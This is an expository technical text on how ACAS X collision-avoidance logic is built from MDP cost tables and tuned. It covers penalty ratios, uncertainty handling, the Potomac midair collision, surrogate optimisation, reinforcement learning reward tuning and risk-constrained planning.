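Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · minₐ′ Jₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

C is the immediate cost of the advisory, and T is the transition probability. The minimum selects the lowest-cost advisory in each possible next state, so every stored cost already accounts for the best later choices.

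A small example uses a grid of altitudes 100 ft apart, in which an NMAC occurs only if the aircraft are at the same altitude at the end. With no advisory, the intruder's relative altitude stays the same at each step with probability 0.5, and rises or falls by 100 ft with probability 0.25 each. If the ownship climbs, each outcome is 100 ft lower, and if it descends, each is 100 ft higher. An NMAC costs 1. An advisory costs 0.01 at every step, because the grid does not record the previous advisory.

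| Steps left | Intruder's position | No advisory | Climb | Descend | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 ft above | 0 | 0.26 | 0.01 | No advisory |
| 1 | 100 ft above | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.01 | Descend |
| 1 | Same altitude | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.26 | Climb or descend |
| 2 | 200 ft above | 0.0025 | 0.08 | 0.01 | No advisory |
| 2 | 100 ft above | 0.07 | 0.145 | 0.0125 | Descend |
| 2 | Same altitude | 0.135 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Climb or descend |

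With one step left and the intruder 100 ft above, giving no advisory leaves a 25% chance of an NMAC, for an expected cost of 0.25. Advising a descent puts the intruder 100, 200 or 300 ft above, so an NMAC can't occur and the only cost is the 0.01 for the advisory.

The rows for two steps left use these results. If the intruder is 200 ft above and the system gives no advisory, there is a one-in-four chance that the intruder will be 100 ft above at the next step, where the best choice costs 0.01. The other possible states cost nothing. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.0025, which is less than the 0.01 cost of descending now, so the system waits. All of this expected cost comes from the possible later advisory, since the later descent always prevents the NMAC.

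The full table comes from repeating the same calculation over 40 seconds. While neither pilot is following an advisory, the model includes five possibilities each second. Neither aircraft accelerates with probability one third. In the other four cases, each with probability one sixth, one of the two aircraft accelerates either up or down at 3 ft/s². When the result falls between grid points, the calculation divides its probability among the neighbouring points. For example, a relative altitude of 130 ft counts as 100 ft with a weight of 70% and as 200 ft with a weight of 30%.

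### What each cost suppresses

The FAA briefing *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (Castle, 2014) illustrates the costs with the five values that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had used. It lists them as rewards, so the costs are negative.

| Event | Reward | When it applies | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC | −1 | Once | Makes the system alert at all |
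| Alert | −0.01 | When the first advisory begins | Suppresses nuisance alerts |
| Reversal | −0.01 | When a climb becomes a descent, or the opposite | Suppresses changes of direction |
| Strengthening | −0.009 | When the required vertical rate increases | Suppresses demands for harder manoeuvres |
| Clear of conflict | +0.0001 | Every second without an advisory | Ends advisories that the aircraft no longer needs |

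Castle told a safety forum in Brussels that an alert is one-hundredth as important as a near mid-air collision (NMAC) (Rosenkrans, *ACAS X*, 2014). The NMAC penalty is therefore 100 times the alert penalty when the alert penalty is applied once.

The clear-of-conflict reward changes this ratio slightly. An advisory that lasts 20 seconds forfeits 0.002 of reward, so its total cost is 0.012 and the ratio falls to about 83. Without the reward, keeping an advisory in force would add no cost, and the model would not favor canceling it once the danger had passed. The reward is small, so it takes 100 seconds without an advisory to offset the cost of one alert.

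The cost of a reversal also affects the first advisory. If an early climb has a 30% chance of needing a reversal, its expected cost rises by 0.003, which is a reason to wait for better information or choose the other direction. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos gave strengthening a lower cost than reversal because it requires a less severe manoeuvre. An encounter with an alert, a strengthening and a reversal costs 0.029 in total, the same as a 2.9% chance of an NMAC.

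Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos chose these values "somewhat arbitrarily", and the engineers who built ACAS X later spent more than a year tuning the logic.

### When the time to closest approach is uncertain

The table treats τ as a known number, but the intruder may turn, and the aircraft may never come close horizontally. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, dealt with this by splitting the problem into a vertical part, which the advisories control, and a horizontal part, which they do not. The split requires three conditions:

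1. Advisories have no effect on horizontal motion.
2. The charges for alerts, strengthenings and reversals depend only on the vertical part.
3. The encounter ends when the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally, and the NMAC charge at that point depends only on their altitudes.

The vertical table contains the cost Jₖ of each advisory for every known time k. A second table contains, for every horizontal situation, the probability Dₖ that the aircraft will first come within 500 ft in exactly k seconds. In flight, the system multiplies each cost by the matching probability and adds up the results:

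J(s, a) = Σₖ Dₖ · Jₖ(s, a) + D′ · J′(s, a)

D′ is the probability that the aircraft do not come within 500 ft during the period the table covers, and J′ is the cost of the advisory in that case.

Suppose the two aircraft will either come within 500 ft of each other in 15 seconds or not at all. If they do, descending costs 0.015 and giving no advisory costs 0.040. If they do not, descending costs 0.010 and giving no advisory costs nothing. With a 60% chance that they come close, the expected cost is 0.013 for descending and 0.024 for giving no advisory, so the system tells the pilot to descend. With a 20% chance, the expected costs are 0.011 and 0.008, so the system gives no advisory.

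Using two separate tables instead of one cuts the memory needed from more than a terabyte to about 500 MB. The vertical part has about 213,000 states for each value of τ and the horizontal part has 730,000, so a single table covering every combination would have about 155 billion states.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested the method in a million simulated encounters. They compared it with TCAS and with a version that estimated τ as a single number by dividing the range by the closing speed. In this test they reduced the penalty for an alert to 0.001, which gives a penalty ratio of 1,000.

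| System | NMACs | Encounters with alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with the full distribution of τ | 2 | 540,113 | 1,242 |
| Table with a single estimate of τ | 1 | 939,745 | 129 |
| TCAS version 7.1 | 101 | 994,640 | 193,582 |

Using the full distribution removed about 400,000 alerts, because the system could recognise aircraft that were likely to pass well to one side. At 0.001 each, those alerts have the same total cost as 400 NMACs. The difference between one and two NMACs could easily be due to chance. Another version estimated the distribution in flight from 100 random samples and had 11 NMACs, which is consistent with sampling being poor at capturing rare events.

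The comparison with TCAS was run under conditions that favour the tables, because the simulated aircraft accelerated at random, as the model behind the tables assumes, and flew almost head-on at 43,000 ft, where TCAS is most sensitive. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that measuring the system's expected performance would require more realistic encounters.

The split is also an approximation, because each cost Jₖ assumes that the system will know k exactly when it chooses all its later advisories. The calculation therefore includes the uncertainty about τ in the present choice but ignores it from the next second on, which makes waiting look better than it is.

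### Looking up a belief

Altitudes and vertical rates are uncertain as well. Katz and colleagues explain that the tracking software in ACAS X passes on a belief in the form of weighted samples, each of which is a possible state. For each sample, the system reads the costs at the surrounding grid points and interpolates between them. It then averages the costs over the samples and chooses the advisory a with the lowest value of

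Σₛ b(s) · J(s, a).

This is the QMDP approximation.

In the small grid, suppose one step is left and the system's belief is 0.85 that the intruder is 100 ft above and 0.15 that it is 100 ft below. Descending has a cost of 0.01 in the first case and 0.51 in the second, for an average of 0.085. Climbing has an average cost of 0.435, and giving no advisory has a cost of 0.25 in either case, so the system advises the pilot to descend. If the belief is 0.5 for each position, climbing and descending both have an average cost of 0.26. Giving no advisory is then slightly better, even though the system would issue an advisory if either position were certain.

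The expected costs of different advisories can be very close. In one simulated encounter from Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, an intruder approached head-on while climbing at about 1,100 ft/min. With 25 seconds left, the expected cost was 0.012 for descending, 0.013 for giving no advisory and 0.020 for climbing. The first two were close because the system could still issue the same advisory a second later at the same cost. It advised the pilot to descend, later strengthened the advisory, and the aircraft passed 396 ft apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS first advised the pilot to climb, then reversed the advisory ten seconds later, and the vertical separation was only 94 ft.

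QMDP does not account for the value of the information a manoeuvre provides. It calculates every cost in the table without the observation function O, which describes the sensor, and on the assumption that the system will know the exact state from the next second on, whatever the aircraft does now.

Suppose that an intruder is outside a camera's field of view, and that a turn with a cost of 0.01 would reveal it and lower the NMAC probability by 5 percentage points. The turn has a net benefit of 0.04. QMDP counts the cost but not the benefit, because it assumes that the intruder's position will be known a second later whether or not the ownship turns. A system that relies on QMDP will therefore never manoeuvre only to search, whereas the drone with the camera did so in the early tests.

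Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that QMDP works well on many problems but tends to fail when particular actions greatly reduce the uncertainty.

### Reading the policy plots

The table has millions of numbers, too many to judge by reading, so engineers plot slices of it. A policy plot shows the lowest-cost advisory for each relative altitude and τ, with the vertical rates and the previous advisory held constant. When both aircraft are flying level, the plot has one region where the intruder is above and the advisory is to descend, and a mirror-image region where the intruder is below and the advisory is to climb.

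When a lot of time remains, a notch cuts into these regions where the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. The system waits there because it is unclear whether the intruder will end up above or below. Suppose each is equally likely, ten more seconds will show which it will be, and in half of cases the intruder will then be far enough away to need no advisory. Waiting has an expected alert cost of 0.005. Climbing now costs 0.01 for the alert plus 0.005 for the 50% chance of a reversal, so waiting is better unless it raises the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point.

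At the shortest times, the system gives no advisory, because the model pilot could not respond before the aircraft meet.

Stopping the calculation at τ = 0 created another region where the system issued no advisories, which the designers did not want. Two aircraft on nearly parallel paths can stay within 500 ft of each other horizontally for many seconds, during which an advisory could still help. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos corrected this by adding five more steps at τ = 0, so the system also issued advisories to aircraft that were already close.

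The plots lose their symmetry when the ownship is climbing. If it is climbing at 1,500 ft/min and the intruder is level, the system sometimes advises the pilot to keep climbing even though the intruder is above. The ownship gains 125 ft during the pilot's five-second delay and about another 40 ft while it stops climbing at 0.25 g. If the intruder is 100 ft above and little time is left, passing above it is safer, because an instruction to descend would first carry the ownship up through the intruder's altitude and then back down towards the intruder.

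### Costs added in flight

The table leaves out some considerations because they would make it too large. For example, dividing height above the ground into 20 ranges would multiply the number of states by 20. ACAS X accounts for these considerations by adding *online costs* to the values it looks up. Katz and colleagues list uses including preventing descents near the ground, adapting the advice to a particular type of aircraft and coordinating with other aircraft.

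Engineers can change an online cost without recomputing the table, but the backward calculation does not include that cost. The stored cost of waiting is therefore calculated as if every advisory will still be available later, although an online cost may be about to rule some out. For example, if the system stops issuing resolution advisories (RAs) below 900 ft, an aircraft 1,000 ft above the ground and descending towards a runway at 700 ft/min will lose them in about nine seconds. Waiting ten seconds for better information may have the lowest stored cost, but by then the system can no longer issue an RA.

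### Coordination and several intruders

ACAS X coordinates its advisories with other equipped aircraft in the same way as TCAS, so the two systems can work together. The aircraft whose transponder has the lower identification number is the leader and chooses first. It then sends a restriction such as "do not climb", and the other aircraft adds a large online cost to every advisory that would violate it. Katz and colleagues note that choosing both manoeuvres jointly would give better results but would require more communication and computation.

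Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs and descents. Two aircraft that meet head-on should turn the same way, for example both to the right, but when one is overtaking the other, they should turn opposite ways. The best combination is less obvious when their paths cross at an angle. The version for unmanned aircraft chooses its coordination message using a separate table, which engineers computed from another Markov decision process whose actions are the messages.

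When there are several intruders, the system looks up the cost of each advisory separately for each intruder. It keeps the highest cost for each advisory, then chooses the advisory for which that cost is lowest. In the example below, one intruder is above the ownship and another is below.

| | Climb | Descend | No advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for the intruder above | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Cost for the intruder below | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
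| Worst case | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Considered separately, the intruder above would lead to a descend advisory and the one below to a climb advisory. TCAS would need special rules to settle this conflict. ACAS X gives no advisory because that option has the lowest worst-case cost, 0.15.

This method does not account for how risks add up. Suppose there are three intruders, and giving no advisory costs 0.10 for each, while climbing costs 0.12 for one and 0.01 for each of the others. The system gives no advisory because the worst-case cost is 0.10 without one and 0.12 with a climb, even though the total costs are 0.30 and 0.14. Adding the costs would also be flawed, because it would count the cost of the same alert three times.

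### Variants and their approval

All versions of ACAS X use this method, with different sensors, advisories and costs. The table shows how far each had progressed, according to Katz and colleagues and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The dates for Xu and sXu are those of the standards DO-386 and DO-396 from RTCA, the US organisation that develops avionics standards.

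| Variant | Intended for | Advisories | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xa | Large aircraft that now carry TCAS | Vertical, as in TCAS | Standard complete in 2018; approved for use in the US and Europe; none in service in January 2026 |
| Xo | Special operations, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways | As Xa, with different alerting for selected aircraft | Same FAA order as Xa |
| Xu | Unmanned aircraft | Vertical and horizontal | Standard published in 2020 |
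| sXu | Small unmanned aircraft | Vertical and horizontal | Standard published in 2022 |
| Xr | Helicopters | Vertical and horizontal | Standard still in draft in January 2026 |

Before anyone in the United States can fly with equipment built to a standard, the FAA must issue a Technical Standard Order, which sets requirements for manufacturers' equipment, and then approve the installation for each type of aircraft. Order C-219 covers ACAS Xa and Xo.

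FAA studies found that ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% in simulation and reduced alerts by 65% compared with TCAS. It still had no users more than seven years after engineers completed the standard. European rules did not recognise it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify in Europe. No regulation requires airlines to switch, and manufacturers can keep producing existing TCAS models indefinitely, although the FAA stopped certifying new ones in March 2022.

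### The Potomac collision

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet carried TCAS, which was tracking the helicopter through its transponder, and the crew heard "traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision. Under airline procedures, pilots were to look for the other aircraft after such an alert, but not to manoeuvre on the alert alone. An RA would have given them a manoeuvre to follow, but TCAS does not issue RAs to a descending aircraft below 900 ft above the ground, or to a climbing one below 1,100 ft.

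*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the NTSB, describes these limits as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts. When engineers set them, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off were causing RAs in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which can help reduce such alerts, but the NTSB found that nobody had adjusted the limits.

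ACAS Xa has the same limits, and they override the table's balance between collisions and alerts. In an example from Castle's briefing, giving no alert costs 0.8 and climbing costs 0.2, so climbing reduces the cost by as much as a 60-percentage-point cut in the NMAC probability would. Below the limit, the system still issues no RA. The prohibition acts like an infinite cost on issuing an RA, so raising the collision penalty in the table cannot produce one there.

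A designer could replace the prohibition with a moderate online cost. If an alert near the ground had an extra cost of 0.1 on top of the usual 0.01, the system would issue an advisory only if it lowered the NMAC probability by more than 11 percentage points. Descents would need a stricter rule because the aircraft could hit the ground.

Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident with several systems, running each at least 100 times with different surveillance errors. The simulated pilots ignored traffic alerts and followed the first RA after five seconds.

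| System | Lowest altitude for RAs | Reduction in NMAC risk |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet | 300 ft | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet | 300 ft | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS on the jet | Unchanged for the jet | More than 50% |

With its present limits, ACAS Xa would not have issued an RA. Wagner reports that it would have given the traffic alert eight seconds earlier than TCAS. Allowing TCAS to issue RAs down to 300 ft removed about two-thirds of the risk without changing how it chooses them. In this encounter, therefore, the altitude limit made more difference than the optimised table.

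The ACAS Xr result came from a draft design, which reduced the risk because the helicopter's crew would also have received advice. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA's programme manager testified that the crew would have had a traffic alert 73 seconds before the collision. The draft design stops issuing alerts below 200 ft, about the height at which helicopters fly along that part of the river, so it could not help in some runs. Lincoln Laboratory expected a significantly larger benefit with a 100 ft cut-off.

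These percentages apply to one encounter in which the aircraft were on course to collide, so they do not measure how many extra alerts lower limits would cause during ordinary landings. One airline captain told investigators that helicopters near the same airport had caused several traffic alerts and at least one RA. In one case, the helicopter's crew already had the jet in sight.

The NTSB wants the FAA to lower the limits in ACAS Xa, and it objected to a House bill that required only a study of whether this was feasible. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* reports that the NTSB later accepted a revised bill, which a House committee approved unanimously. The Senate had passed a different bill. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed in principle on 17 November 2026 to require equipment that receives the positions other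 aircraft broadcast, but Congress still had to pass the law. Such equipment can show pilots nearby traffic and warn them about it, but it does not issue RAs.

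## Ways of choosing the penalty, or replacing it with a risk limit

A designer could set the penalty ratio by estimating what a collision and an alert each cost in money. The ratio of 100 in the early ACAS X table did not come from such an estimate and would be hard to defend as one. If a collision between two airliners costs $1 billion, and at most about one NMAC in ten is a collision, then an NMAC costs up to $100 million on average. A ratio of 100 then implies that an alert costs up to $1 million, which is far more than the cost of the fuel and delay from a half-minute climb.

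A low ratio can still be reasonable, because the penalties also have to make up for what the model leaves out. A model that treats every encounter as head-on overstates the danger, and a higher alert penalty offsets part of that error. Frequent nuisance alerts may also lead pilots to ignore real ones, which raises the collision risk in a way the model does not represent. In practice, designers therefore adjust the ratio until the system performs acceptably in simulation.

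### Sweeping the penalty

A designer can make this adjustment systematically with a sweep, which involves solving the model at many ratios, simulating each policy, and plotting its collision risk against its alerts or deviations. Temizer and colleagues did this for their drone in 2010. *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone, 2016) used sweeps to compare three ways of steering an unmanned aircraft. In its simulation, both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speed, the intruder turns at random, and the unmanned aircraft has a perfect sensor.

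- *Fixed distance.* A hand-written rule assumes that the intruder will hold its heading. It picks the heading closest to the goal that keeps the aircraft a set distance apart, between 250 and 500 m.
- *Variable distance.* The same rule picks the heading, but an optimised policy keeps changing the distance, between 500 and 2,000 ft.
- *Direct control.* An optimised policy chooses the turn rate itself.

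The variable-distance method is a compromise, since regulators may trust a short rule more readily than a computed policy.

The model applies a penalty of 100 the first time the ownship leaves its straight path and no penalty for later turns. Sunberg and colleagues reasoned that a departure of any size might disrupt a schedule or need a person's attention. For the variable-distance method, they raised the NMAC penalty from 100 to 31,600, so its ratio to the departure penalty went from 1 to 316. An NMAC also ends the encounter before the ownship can earn a reward of 100 for reaching its goal, which makes the effective ratio at the lowest setting closer to 2.

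At a risk ratio of 5%, the fixed-distance rule caused 31% more deviations than direct control, and the variable-distance method caused 18% more. Sunberg and colleagues call these increases the price of using a trusted rule. Comparing one setting of each method would have been misleading, because any of the three can look safer than the others if its designer accepts more deviations.

They counted deviations in 10,000 encounters, of which 1,009 would have ended in an NMAC if the ownship had kept its path. At a 5% risk ratio, only about 50 NMACs would remain in that set. They therefore measured risk on another 10,000 encounters, all of which would have ended in an NMAC without a deviation. About 500 NMACs would remain in this set at the same risk ratio, which cuts the ratio's margin of error from roughly 1.3 percentage points to 0.4. However, induced NMACs cannot occur in the second set, so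 the true risk ratios could be higher.

A designer with a safety target can also search for the penalty that meets it. If a penalty of 1,000 gives a risk ratio of 8% and one of 10,000 gives 3%, a designer aiming for 5% tries a value in between and keeps narrowing the interval. This works when risk falls smoothly as the penalty rises, but it can miss the target when risk jumps between neighbouring settings, as it did in both of the earlier drone sweeps.

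The slope of the curve at each point is the number of extra deviations needed to prevent one more NMAC. To choose a point, someone has to decide how many extra deviations are acceptable.

### Tuning ACAS X by hand

ACAS X has many more costs than a simple sweep can cover, and its designers judged it on many more measures. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months of tuning that produced nine versions of the logic. The designers grouped the measures into safety, disruption to normal traffic, and acceptability to pilots. For safety, they simulated millions of encounters from the US encounter model. For the other two, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters involving aircraft with TCAS in 21 busy terminal areas.

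ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every measure. After each version, the engineers ranked the shortfalls, changed the costs most closely related to them, and recomputed the table.

The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite. The system can always avoid a second reversal by keeping its current direction, so an infinite penalty works here, although it does not work for collisions.

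The first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more alerts to climb or descend. The engineers raised the general penalty for alerts and added a penalty that depends on the difference between the aircraft's vertical rate and the advised one. Later versions replaced many of the climb and descend alerts with advice to level off or limit vertical speed. Changing only the ratio between the collision and alert penalties could not have done this, because that ratio is the same for every type of alert.

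| Measure | Ninth version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 59% lower (1.48% against 3.60%) |
| All alerts | 59% fewer |
| Disruptive alerts | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | 65% fewer |
| Advisories to cross the intruder's altitude | 53% fewer |
| Strengthened advisories | 6% more |

The new cost causes the increase in strengthened advisories. ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory expected to be safe and sometimes has to strengthen it later. TCAS often starts with a climb or descent and then weakens it.

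Much of the reduction in alerts came from encounters in which aircraft pass with 500 ft of vertical separation under visual procedures, which is normal and safe. These encounters account for about half of TCAS alerts in US terminal areas, and ACAS X gave 67% fewer alerts in them.

Holland and colleagues tuned and tested the system on the same recorded encounters, so the reductions in alerts may be somewhat smaller for new traffic. The figures are also for a prototype, and the FAA's later studies of ACAS Xa found a smaller safety gain and a slightly larger reduction in alerts. Different test encounters could explain part of that change.

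### Searching with a surrogate model

Hand-tuning is slow partly because each new set of costs requires a new table and a large simulation. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, Lepird (2015) reports that one evaluation took 20 to 25 minutes on 512 computers. Running a genetic algorithm, which creates new candidates by combining and altering the best earlier ones, would have taken nearly three months for 50 generations of 100 candidates.

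A surrogate model is a statistical approximation that predicts the result of a simulation without running it. The search has four steps:

1. Simulate an initial group of cost settings, spread across the possible range.
2. Fit a smooth surface to the results. The usual technique, Kriging, predicts the score of any untested setting and gives a margin of error, which is larger far from the tested settings.
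3. Simulate the setting with the highest *expected improvement* over the best score so far.
4. Add the new result, refit the surface and repeat.

If lower scores are better, the best score so far is y*, and the model predicts a score ŷ with standard deviation s, then the expected improvement is

(y* − ŷ) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (y* − ŷ)/s.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. Suppose the lowest score so far, which is the best, is 0.50. A first setting has a predicted score of 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a second has a predicted score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Their expected improvements are about 0.020 and 0.031, respectively. The search tests the second setting next because it has a fair chance of scoring much better, even though its predicted score is worse.

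In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, Smith (2013) used this method to tune ACAS X for aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways. Such parallel approaches produced 13% of the RAs in busy US regions between October 2010 and March 2011, and 93% of those around San Francisco. TCAS alerts so often during these approaches that pilots frequently switch its RAs off. The costs that suited cruising flight did not suit these approaches, so Smith identified the settings that mattered most and then tested 80 combinations that the surrogate search proposed. The tuned system was safer than TCAS and produced fewer nuisance alerts.

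The search needs a single score, so the designer has to assign a weight to each measure. Unlike the penalties, which apply inside the simplified Markov decision process, these weights apply to results from realistic simulations, so the search can find penalties that compensate for the model's errors. Choosing the weights is still a judgement about how much risk to accept. Smith repeated the search with different weights on the risk ratio and the nuisance alert rate, ranging from a 97.5/2.5 split to an 80/20 split.

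### Asking experts to compare designs

Most people find it hard to say whether safety should have a weight of 0.90 or 0.95, but they can say which of two designs they prefer. Lepird developed a preference elicitation method that infers the weights from such comparisons.

Suppose design A scores 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for avoiding alerts, while design B scores 0.7 and 0.8. If w is the weight on safety, an expert who prefers B implies that

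0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) < 0.7w + 0.8(1 − w),

so w is below two-thirds. Further comparisons narrow the range. Lepird's method keeps a probability distribution over the weights, allows for mistaken answers, and picks the pair of designs whose comparison should reduce the uncertainty most. In tests with a simulated expert who sometimes gave inconsistent answers, it continued to approach the true weights, while an older method using linear programming stopped improving.

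In a small test on ACAS X, Lepird started with weights of 0.99 on the NMAC rate and 0.01 on the alert rate. The search concentrated on safety and returned designs with more alerts than the expert wanted. After the first 50 designs, the expert's comparisons changed the weights to 0.508 and 0.492. The formula divides each rate by a target, so these nearly equal weights do not mean that the expert thought an NMAC was about as bad as an alert. If the targets were 5 NMACs and 40,000 alerts per 100,000 encounters, one NMAC would count as much as about 8,000 alerts under the new weights when both rates are on target, compared with about 800,000 under the original weights.

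The full application tuned eight penalties against twelve measures and took several months. Lepird presented five of the best designs to the FAA, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, potential manufacturers and pilot associations. These groups thought that two measures were better than necessary and that three others needed work. Their comparisons raised the weight on one of those three from 0.05 to 0.23. In the next round of designs, all three improved and the two strong measures barely changed, but several other measures became worse. Lepird warns that some improvement was likely anyway, because the second search continued from where the first had stopped.

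Lepird withheld the names of the twelve measures to avoid putting the sponsor's priorities "on public trial". The published weights therefore do not show how much collision risk the consulted groups would accept for fewer alerts. Passengers did not take part directly in the comparisons, although regulators may represent their interests.

### Tuning a system that learns its policy

All these methods rely on the same penalties producing the same policy each time. This holds for ACAS X because dynamic programming computes the table exactly. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error in simulated encounters, and the resulting policy depends partly on chance.

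Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, used a surrogate model to tune the reward function of such a system for unmanned aircraft. They fixed the NMAC penalty at 1 and searched over the penalties for issuing, reversing and ending an alert. A single network can handle both vertical and horizontal motion, for which ACAS Xu needs two tables, and can command a climb and a turn at once.

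Because training was unpredictable, the researchers trained three networks at each setting. At one setting, the three gave alerts in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. The surrogate search kept returning to settings like this because it explored more where results were scattered. The researchers had to choose some settings by hand and rejected others that gave unstable results.

Of the 147 settings tried, the one chosen had an alert cost of 0.0007, down from 0.01 before tuning. The ratio of the NMAC penalty to the cost of each alert action therefore rose from 100 to about 1,430. The table gives the results for 50,000 encounters, half of which would have ended in an NMAC without a collision avoidance system.

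| System | Encounters with an NMAC | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before tuning | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Network after tuning | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

Tuning reduced NMACs by 61% and reversals by 75%, but the network remained worse than ACAS Xu on all three measures. Cone and colleagues tuned and tested the network on the same encounters, which favours it.

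Their score gave safety a weight of only 0.05, against 0.80 for alerts and 0.15 for reversals, because many of the networks avoided NMACs by alerting in almost every encounter. Safety still contributed more than half of the chosen network's score, because the score squares the ratio of each measure to its target, and the network's NMAC rate during tuning was about six times the target.

### Setting a limit on risk

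Instead of searching for a penalty that gives an acceptable risk, a designer can state the acceptable risk directly. The problem is then to minimise the expected number of manoeuvres M(π) over all policies π, subject to

P(π) ≤ Δ,

where P(π) is the collision probability and Δ is the limit.

The standard way to solve a problem with a limit is to turn it into one with a price. The *Lagrangian* adds a charge C for any risk above the limit and a credit for any risk below it:

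L(π, C) = M(π) + C [P(π) − Δ].

For a fixed C, CΔ is the same for every policy, so minimising L is the same as minimising M(π) + C × P(π). This is the penalty model with the penalty for a manoeuvre set to 1, so C is the penalty ratio.

Suppose the best policy at some ratio C has a collision probability of exactly Δ. No other policy within the limit can need fewer manoeuvres, because its total cost would then be lower than the best policy's. Setting the penalty at this ratio therefore also solves the problem with the risk limit.

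The ratio C is called the *shadow price* of the limit, because it gives the number of manoeuvres saved per extra collision allowed when the limit is loosened slightly. In the earlier two-stage example, waiting leads to 20 collisions and 200 manoeuvres in 10,000 encounters, while acting at once leads to no collisions and 10,000 manoeuvres. If the limit is 10 collisions, the ownship can wait in a randomly chosen half of encounters and act at once in the rest, which leads to 5,100 manoeuvres on average. Raising the limit to 11 allows it to wait in 55% of encounters, which reduces the average to 4,610. The saving is 490 manoeuvres, which equals the value of C at which the two policies have the same total penalty.

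*Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) uses this relation to trace the trade-off between cost and the probability of reaching a target safely. A planner can also adjust the penalty automatically through dual ascent, raising the penalty when the estimated risk is above the limit and lowering it when the risk is below. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) cites several POMDP planners that use this method. In the two-stage example, the penalty would settle around 490, and the planner would keep switching between waiting and acting immediately.

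### Efficient policies that no penalty selects

Choosing actions at random can be the best way to meet a risk limit, but it is awkward in aviation because two identical encounters could lead to different advice. If the designer requires a *deterministic* policy, which always does the same thing in the same situation, a sweep over penalty values may miss the best one.

Suppose the two-stage example has a fourth policy, with 8 collisions and 7,000 manoeuvres in 10,000 encounters. It meets the limit of 10 collisions with 3,000 fewer manoeuvres than acting at once, and no other deterministic policy in the example meets the limit with fewer. Its total cost at a ratio of C is 7,000 + 8C, which is lower than the cost of acting at once only if C is below 375, and lower than the cost of waiting only if C is above about 567. No ratio meets both conditions, so a designer who sweeps the ratio will never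 find this policy, however finely spaced the settings are.

On a plot of manoeuvres against collisions, the fourth policy lies above the straight line between waiting and acting at once. Minimising a weighted sum finds only points on the lower edge of the set, where the edge bulges towards the origin. With many states, the gaps between neighbouring policies on this edge are often small. The large jumps in the earlier drone sweeps suggest that the gaps can also be wide, although inexact solvers could also have caused those jumps.

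Lepird noted the same weakness in weighted scores and used a genetic algorithm to search for the whole set of efficient designs for the part of ACAS X that issues traffic alerts. The results revealed a flaw in the alert logic, and correcting it improved every measure for those alerts. The number of efficient designs grows exponentially with the number of measures, so this kind of search becomes impractical when there are many.

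### Planning under a limit when the state is hidden

A *constrained POMDP* limits the expected total of some quantity, while a *chance-constrained POMDP* limits the probability that a bad event ever happens. The two limits are equivalent if the quantity counts only the first collision, but not if it counts every time step an intruder spends in the protected zone. For example, if an intruder has a 1% chance of entering the zone and would then stay for ten steps, the expected number of steps inside is 0.1, but the probability of entry is 0.01.

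A chance constraint can also apply to a running total. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies limits on the probability that a total cost exceeds a budget, and allows the policy to depend on past events as well as the current state. For example, if an operator requires 95% of flights to spend less than a minute off their route, whether a 20-second deviation is acceptable depends on how long the aircraft has already been off its route.

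Other planners apply the limit separately to each time step, as *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) does for robots among moving obstacles. The total risk over an encounter can then be much higher than the limit. With a limit of 0.1% per second, the collision probability over a 40-second encounter could reach nearly 4% if the risks in different seconds were independent.

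ConstrainedZero, the planner by Moss and colleagues, limits the probability of failure over the whole encounter, to 1% in its aircraft test. For each action, the planner combines the probability p of failing now with the estimated probability p′ of failing later:

p + δ(1 − p)p′.

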